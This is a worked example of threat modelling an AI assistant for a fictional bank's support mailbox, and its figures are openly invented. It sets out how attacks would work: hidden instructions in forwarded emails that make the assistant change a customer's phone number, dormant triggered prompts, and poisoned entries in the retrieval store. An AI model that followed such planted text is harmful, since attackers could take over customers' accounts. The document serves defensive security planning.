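A bank with 400,000 customers wants an AI assistant for its support mailbox, which receives 1,500 emails a day. The bank, its staff and all the figures about it are invented. The assistant reads each email and answers from an internal store of help articles, fee tables and procedures. It can look up the sender's customer record, open a ticket for an employee, and change a customer's phone number, email address or postal address. It sends replies without an employee's approval. The bank rents the language model from a supplier through an interface.

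Changing a customer's phone number is a security risk because this bank sends one-time login codes to the number on file. Anyone who can replace that number can receive those codes, which are part of what they need to get into the account.

### Boundary, parties and assets

The boundary includes the mail server, the assistant's software, the document store, the ticket system and the logs. It also includes three pieces of ordinary code: a record service that looks up customers, a contact service that changes their details, and a reply service that sends the answers. Payments and the supplier's servers are outside the boundary, but everything the model reads goes to those servers, so the contract has to limit what the supplier may keep.

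In ETSI's terms, the supplier is the model's developer. The bank is the developer of the system around the model, the system operator and the data custodian. Its customers are end-users. The bank does not train any models, so it needs only six of the seven lifecycle phases. Data collection here means filling the document store.

When the team draws the data flows, it finds one that nobody had mentioned. Every night, a job adds summaries of closed tickets to the document store so that the assistant can reuse old answers. A stranger's email can become a ticket, then a summary, then part of the answer to another customer. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers this kind of route, lists email among the possible targets, and warns that planted text can affect many users. A summary could also carry one customer's details into another's reply. The team removes the job,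 which is easy before launch, and an editor will write up useful answers by hand instead.

The inventory has ten assets:

| Phase | Asset | Protect first | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | List of the assistant's permissions | Integrity | Security manager |
| Data collection | Document store | Integrity | Content editor |
| Evaluation | Test environment and its keys | Integrity | Test lead |
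| Deployment | Customer records | Confidentiality | Customer-data lead |
| Deployment | Customers' contact details | Integrity | Customer-data lead |
| Deployment | System prompt | Integrity | Platform lead |
| Deployment | The assistant's access keys | Confidentiality | Platform lead |
| Deployment | Mailbox and ticket queue | Availability | Platform lead |
| Maintenance | Behaviour of the rented model | Integrity | Supplier |
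| Retirement | Logs, leftover copies and old keys | Confidentiality | Platform lead |

### Twelve candidate threats

The team takes ten candidates from the catalogues (ATLAS 2026.05, AI 100-2 E2025 and OWASP's 2026 list for language models) and adds two from its own diagram.

| Candidate | Reference | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Text in an email makes the assistant change a customer's phone number | AML.T0051.001; NISTAML.015; LLM01:2026 | Keep |
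| Someone plants a false entry in the document store | AML.T0070 | Keep |
| A reply contains another customer's record | AML.T0057; LLM02:2026 | Keep |
| The supplier changes the model without notice | No close match | Keep |
| An instruction lies dormant in a conversation until a later request | AML.T0051.002 | Keep |
| A stranger forges or takes over a customer's email address and asks for a change | No AI entry; spoofing in STRIDE | Keep |
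| An intruder steals the assistant's access keys | AML.T0012 | Keep |
| Long emails use up the model budget | NISTAML.014 | Keep |
| A user types malicious instructions straight into the model | AML.T0051.000 | Drop. Nobody has a prompt box. Reopen if the bank adds a chat window |
| A prompt copies itself from model to model | AML.T0061 | Drop. No other model reads the assistant's output. Reopen if tickets feed the store again |
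| An attacker refines prompts in private | AML.T0065 | Drop. The bank has no asset there. Reopen if it offers a public test version |
| Someone poisons the bank's training data | NISTAML.013 | Drop. The bank trains nothing. Reopen if it fine-tunes the model |

The first threat is more serious than it looks because customers often forward suspicious messages to the bank to ask whether they are genuine. MITRE's *Indirect* notes that malicious prompts may be hidden from the user, for example in white text on a white background. When a customer forwards such a message in good faith, the mail server correctly verifies the customer's address, and the attacker's text reaches the model with the customer's permissions. Restricting the assistant to the sender's own account wouldn't help, because the attacker is targeting that account.

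The dormant instruction starts the same way. MITRE's *Triggered* describes how a later user action or event can set off a planted prompt. The text might do nothing until the customer reports a new postal address, then make the assistant add a new phone number to the request.

Two of the dropped threats still affect the work. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Self-Replication* would have stayed on the register if the nightly job had been in place, because the job would have fed the assistant tickets it had written itself. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Crafting* describes an attacker who rewrites a prompt until it works consistently. The bank can't prevent that, but its testers should also be able to rewrite and retry their prompts.

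A customer who sends an email is arguably a user of the model, which would move the email threat to MITRE's *Direct* category but leave the requirements the same.

### Ratings

The bank counts losses of $25,000 to $250,000 as moderate, losses above that and up to $1 million as high, and anything larger as very high. The estimates cover one year and assume no safeguards except those mentioned below.

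| Threat | Tried, or occurs | Harm follows | Both | Loss | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in an email | 99% | 90% | 89% | $600,000 | High |
| False entry in the store | 20% | 85% | 17% | $300,000 | Moderate |
| Another customer's record in a reply | 99% | 80% | 79% | $400,000 | High |
| Unannounced model change | 60% | 50% | 30% | $120,000 | Moderate |
| Dormant instruction | 30% | 40% | 12% | $600,000 | Moderate |
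| Forged or hijacked address | 99% | 95% | 94% | $600,000 | High |
| Stolen access keys | 90% | 15% | 14% | $3 million | High |
| Exhausted model budget | 40% | 60% | 24% | $15,000 | Low |

The team estimates the loss from a false entry at $300,000 by supposing that a fraudster gets a fake phone number into the article on lost cards. About 30 customers a day ask about lost cards, so about 150 receive the number before somebody notices on the fifth day. The team guesses that 50 of them call it and lose $6,000 each.

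The team revised its rating for stolen keys during the work. It had put the chance of an attempt at 60%, which made the risk moderate. Then the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert on attackers who automate break-ins with AI agents. The alert reports numerous incidents at US government bodies and critical infrastructure organisations. According to CISA, the tools let attackers reach more targets faster but don't change their techniques or the vulnerabilities they exploit. The team therefore raised the chance of an attempt to 90% and left the chance of harm at 15%.

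The chance of a successful theft has risen only from 9% to about 14%, but the estimate crossed one of the matrix's thresholds, so the risk is now high. The bank follows two of CISA's recommendations, least privilege and phishing-resistant login methods, and makes the keys work only from the assistant's own server. The team now puts the chance of harm at 3%, which lowers the risk to moderate. The security manager accepts that risk in writing for six months.

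The bank uses the same rule as the retailer. A high risk blocks the launch, and a moderate risk needs a named manager's approval. Four of the threats are worth tracing through the full derivation.

### Four threats, eleven requirements

#### Instructions in an email

The team first writes a policy that the support staff can check: an email can start a change of contact details but can't complete it. The customer has to confirm the change in the banking app. Customers without the app get a ticket, and an employee calls them on the number already on file.

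Confirmation in the app also deals with forged addresses and most dormant instructions. But a customer who has just reported a new postal address expects a confirmation request and may tap "yes" without reading it, so the app has to show the exact new details beside the old ones. The protection also depends on how the app identifies people. If it accepts a code sent by email as a login, someone who has taken over a customer's mailbox can confirm a change they requested themselves. The customer-data lead has to check whether the app accepts such codes, because the app is outside the boundary.

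A second requirement concerns design: the security manager may grant the assistant a new permission only after the team has rated its threats.

#### A false entry in the document store

MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* describes entries written to be retrieved whenever someone asks a particular question, which is what the fraudster in the lost-card story needs. The entry needn't contain instructions, because a model that answers faithfully from the store will repeat the false number.

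With the nightly job gone, only employees, or someone using an employee's account, can write to the store. The bank requires a second employee to approve every entry. People who approve forty entries in an afternoon will miss a wrong digit, so the reply service also checks phone numbers and links against a list that the security manager keeps. An attacker with a single stolen account can't alter both the store and the list. Neither safeguard will reliably catch an article that tells customers to read out their card code to a caller.

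MITRE's D3FEND catalogue links attacks to defences and is an obvious source of more ideas, but MITRE has not yet defined the links for this attack.

#### Another customer's record

MITRE's *LLM Data Leakage* lists several sources of leaks, including the data sources connected to a model and information from its other users. The record service guards against leaks from connected data sources by returning only the sender's record. It also leaves out balances and account numbers, because an email address is weak proof of identity for a bank.

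The assistant handles dozens of conversations at once, and a bug could put one customer's email into another's conversation without any query to the record service. The team adds a separate requirement for this, one for the test environment, and two for retiring the system.

#### An unannounced model change

The contract requires the supplier to give the bank 30 days' access to a new model before switching to it. The supplier might forget to report a change or consider it too small to mention, so the bank also sends the model the same 200 test emails every night and counts how many lead to an unexpected action, such as an address change nobody requested.

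The alarm needs a threshold because even an unchanged model's output varies, giving an unexpected result for about 2% of these emails. If the results are independent across emails, an alarm set at ten unexpected results out of 200 goes off by chance on 0.7% of nights, or two or three times a year. If a new model raises the rate of unexpected results to 8%, the alarm has a 96% chance of going off on the first night. If the rate rises only to 4%, the chance is 28% on any one night and about 90% over a week.

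When the alarm goes off, the assistant may only open tickets until the platform lead has investigated. A false alarm means a busy morning for the bank, so two or three a year are tolerable.

### The trace

NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, so the team starts from the moderate baseline, which contains eight of the 11 controls the team needs. The other three are SI-10(5), SI-15 and CM-4(1), all of which NIST lists as candidates for its predictive AI overlay.

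The first part of the trace connects each requirement to its asset, threat, outcome and control. The target ratings are estimates until the tests are done.

| No. | Phase | Asset | Threat, with risk now and target | Outcome | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Deployment | Contact details | Instructions in an email; high to low | PR.AA-03, authentication | IA-11, Re-authentication |
| R2 | Design | List of permissions | Instructions in an email; high to low | ID.RA-07, changes assessed for risk | CM-4, Impact Analyses |
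| R3 | Data collection | Document store | False entry; moderate to low | PR.DS-01, stored data protected | SI-10(5), trusted sources for input |
| R4 | Deployment | Document store | False entry; moderate to low | PR.DS-10, data in use protected | SI-15, Information Output Filtering |
| R5 | Deployment | Customer records | Leaked record; high to low | PR.AA-05, least privilege | AC-3, Access Enforcement |
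| R6 | Deployment | Customer records | Leaked record; high to low | PR.DS-10, data in use protected | SC-4, Information in Shared System Resources |
| R7 | Evaluation | Test environment | Leaked record; high to low | PR.IR-01, environments protected | CM-4(1), Separate Test Environments |
| R8 | Retirement | Old keys | Leaked record; high to low | PR.AA-01, credentials managed | AC-2, Account Management |
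| R9 | Retirement | Logs and copies | Leaked record; high to low | ID.AM-08, assets managed through their lives | SR-12, Component Disposal |
| R10 | Maintenance | Model behaviour | Unannounced change; moderate to low | GV.SC-05, supplier contracts | SR-8, Notification Agreements |
| R11 | Maintenance | Model behaviour | Unannounced change; moderate to low | DE.CM-06, suppliers monitored | CA-7, Continuous Monitoring |

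The second part holds the exact wording, the test and the person responsible.

| No. | Requirement | Acceptance criterion | Responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | When the assistant submits a change of contact details, the contact service shall apply it only after the account's owner confirms the exact new details in the banking app. | Testers bypass the model and send 140 changes with missing, expired, reused or borrowed confirmations, and 20 with valid ones. The service passes if it applies only the 20. | Customer-data lead |
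| R2 | When anyone proposes a new permission for the assistant, the security manager shall grant it only after the team has rated the threats it creates. | Each month, an auditor compares the live permissions with the register. The bank passes if every permission has a rating. | Security manager |
| R3 | When anyone adds or changes an entry, the document store shall withhold it from the assistant until a second employee approves that exact text. | Testers try every way of writing to the store, and edit ten entries after approval. It passes if no unapproved text appears in a search. | Content editor |
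| R4 | When a reply contains a phone number or link that isn't on the bank's list, the reply service shall hold the reply for an employee. | Testers submit 300 such replies in varied formats, and 50 with listed numbers. The service passes if it misses at most eight and sends all 50. | Platform lead |
| R5 | When the assistant looks up a customer, the record service shall return only the record that matches the verified sender. | Testers bypass the model and request other customers' records with every type of query. The service passes if it returns none. | Customer-data lead |
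| R6 | When the assistant prepares a reply, its software shall give the model customer data only from the sender's own emails and record. | Testers put a unique marker in the data of each of 3,000 invented customers and send 6,000 emails, many with the same subject line. The software passes if no reply contains another customer's marker. | Platform lead |
| R7 | When testers run an evaluation, the test environment shall connect only to the supplier's interface and to services that hold invented customers. | Before each evaluation, a reviewer tries to reach the live services from inside. The environment passes if none responds. | Test lead |
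| R8 | When the bank retires the assistant, the platform lead shall revoke its keys within one hour. | In a rehearsal, testers try every old key after an hour. The bank passes if none works. | Platform lead |
| R9 | When the bank retires the assistant, the platform lead shall delete its copies of customer data within 30 days. | In a rehearsal, testers search the logs, search indexes and backups for 100 markers. The bank passes if they find none. | Platform lead |
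| R10 | At least 30 days before it changes the model, the supplier shall give the bank access to the new version. | The bank compares the date of access with the date of each change. The supplier passes if every gap is at least 30 days. | Supplier |
| R11 | When at least ten of the 200 nightly test emails lead to an unexpected action, the monitoring job shall limit the assistant to opening tickets. | Testers feed the job ten sets of results at or above the limit and ten below it. It passes if it acts on only the first ten. | Platform lead |

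The bank needs the supplier's help to meet R9, because the supplier may hold copies too. The contract has to set a deletion date, and the bank will have to rely on the supplier's word that copies have been deleted from systems the bank can't search.

### What the baseline check finds

The team goes through ETSI's 72 provisions. Existing bank policies cover some of them, such as the duty to publish a way of reporting vulnerabilities. The bank does not fully meet provision 5.2.2-5, which requires developers and operators to "create, test and maintain" an incident management plan and a recovery plan for the AI system. It has an incident plan but no written procedure for undoing the assistant's actions.

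When the team tries to write this down, they find it can't be done, because the contact service overwrites the old phone number. If R1 failed and an attacker replaced 200 customers' numbers, the bank would have no record of the correct ones, and the only number it could call to warn each customer would belong to the attacker.

All the outcomes the team had chosen for the email threat were meant to prevent the change, so sorting them by Cybersecurity Framework function would also have exposed the gap. The team had skipped that step. It now adds a row under RC.RP-01 (carrying out the recovery plan) and CP-10 (System Recovery and Reconstitution):

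> **R12.** When the security manager declares an incident, the customer-data lead shall restore the last confirmed contact details of every affected customer within four hours.

The contact service will have to keep old details for 90 days, so it will store more personal data. The test is a drill with 200 invented customers.

### One requirement fails

The results before launch include these:

| No. | Result | Verdict |
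|---|---|---|
| R1 | Applied none of the 140 invalid changes and all 20 valid ones | Pass |
| R3 | No unapproved text appeared in a search | Pass |
| R4 | Missed five of 300 unlisted numbers and links, and sent all 50 listed ones | Pass |
| R5 | Returned no other customer's record | Pass |
| R6 | Three of 6,000 replies contained another customer's marker | **Fail** |
| R7 | No live service responded | Pass |
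| R12 | Restored all 200 customers' details in three hours and ten minutes | Pass |

Customer data leaked even though the record service worked correctly. In all three cases, two customers had sent emails with the subject line "Card declined" within a few minutes of each other. Some mail programs remove the hidden reference that links a reply to earlier messages, and when the assistant's software couldn't find one, it grouped emails by subject.

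Three in 6,000 is 0.05%. At 1,500 emails a day, that would be one leak every 32 hours. The true rate would probably be lower, because the testers repeated subject lines on purpose, but nobody knows how much lower. The leak is still a high risk, so the bank's rule blocks the launch. The head of customer service has two ways forward:

- *Repair the grouping.* The platform lead estimates three weeks.
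- *Launch without conversation history.* The assistant would treat every email as a new one, and employees would handle follow-ups. This takes two days to set up. About 150 emails a day are follow-ups, and at four minutes each they would take employees ten hours a day.

The head of customer service chooses to launch without the history while the repair continues, and this decision expires in six weeks. Leaving out the history also keeps the assistant from reading dormant instructions in earlier emails.

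The testers then run R6 again with new emails, and none of the 6,000 replies contains a wrong marker. A system that still leaked at 0.05% would pass that test only about 5% of the time. This is good evidence that the old fault is gone, but a much rarer one could remain. The approval therefore depends mainly on a code review, which confirms that the software no longer loads earlier messages. When the repaired history is ready, the testers will have to repeat the test, and the dormant instruction will need a new rating.

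### Adding small refunds

Three months later, the bank wants the assistant to refund disputed fees of up to $50 to the customer's own account. R2 applies, and ETSI also requires threat modelling and risk management to cover any new setting or configuration option (5.1.3-1.1).

A $50 limit looks safe until the team considers how many people could use it. If one customer finds a wording that always produces a refund and posts it online, 5,000 others might try it over a weekend. That would cost $250,000, and the risk would be high. A limit per customer wouldn't prevent this, since each person asks only once. The bank needs a limit on the total as well:

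> **R13.** When the assistant requests a refund, the refund service shall pay it only if it would bring the customer's total from such refunds that quarter to no more than $50.
>
> **R14.** When the assistant's refunds for the day reach $2,000, the refund service shall send further requests to an employee.

If somebody notices the trick within five days, the loss is at most $10,000, so the risk is low. The team then filters the trace for rows that mention permissions, keys, actions or the fee rules.

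| Row | What changes |
|---|---|
| List of permissions, and R2 | A new entry with its own rating |
| Inventory | The refund account becomes an asset |
| False entry in the store, and R3 | A false fee rule could now trigger payments, so the team rates the threat again. The wording stays |
| R7 | The test environment needs an imitation refund service |
| R8 | The rehearsal includes one more key |
| R11 | The nightly emails include refund requests, and the team measures the normal rate again |
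| R12 | A new requirement has to cover reversing refunds, because R12 restores only contact details |
| R1, R4, R5, R6, R9 and R10 | Nothing |

The four dropped threats stay dropped, because none of them depended on whether the assistant could pay money. The team tests R13 and R14 by sending requests directly to the refund service, and reruns the R11 test with the new emails.

### Where two competent teams would differ

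Many disagreements would make little difference. If a second team put the chance that someone attacks the document store at 60% instead of 20%, the risk would still be moderate. The team might add a backdoor in the rented model to the register, but the main safeguards against theft and leaks already assume that the model may do whatever an attacker wants. If the team set the alarm at eight unexpected actions, the chance of noticing a rise to 4% on the first night would go up from 28% to 55%, but false alarms would rise from two or three a year to about 18.

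If the team rated the integrity of contact details as high, the whole system would need the high baseline instead of the moderate one. The bank would have to budget for a great deal of extra work on its infrastructure, but the two parts of the trace would look almost the same, because the high baseline includes only one of the three controls the team had to add, CM-4(1).

Disagreement over what the assistant should be allowed to do would matter far more. A cautious team might bar it from discussing any customer's record by email and have it refer those questions to the banking app. R5 would then be unnecessary and a hijacked mailbox would reveal less, but the assistant could answer only general questions.

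Reusing old answers makes the assistant noticeably better, so another team might keep the nightly job and filter the summaries for suspicious text. Strangers could then write to the document store by sending an email. An attempt would go from unlikely to almost certain, and with the same estimates of harm and loss, the risk from a false entry would rise from moderate to high. The self-replicating prompt would return to the register, and the bank would depend on a filter that attackers could test as often as they liked.
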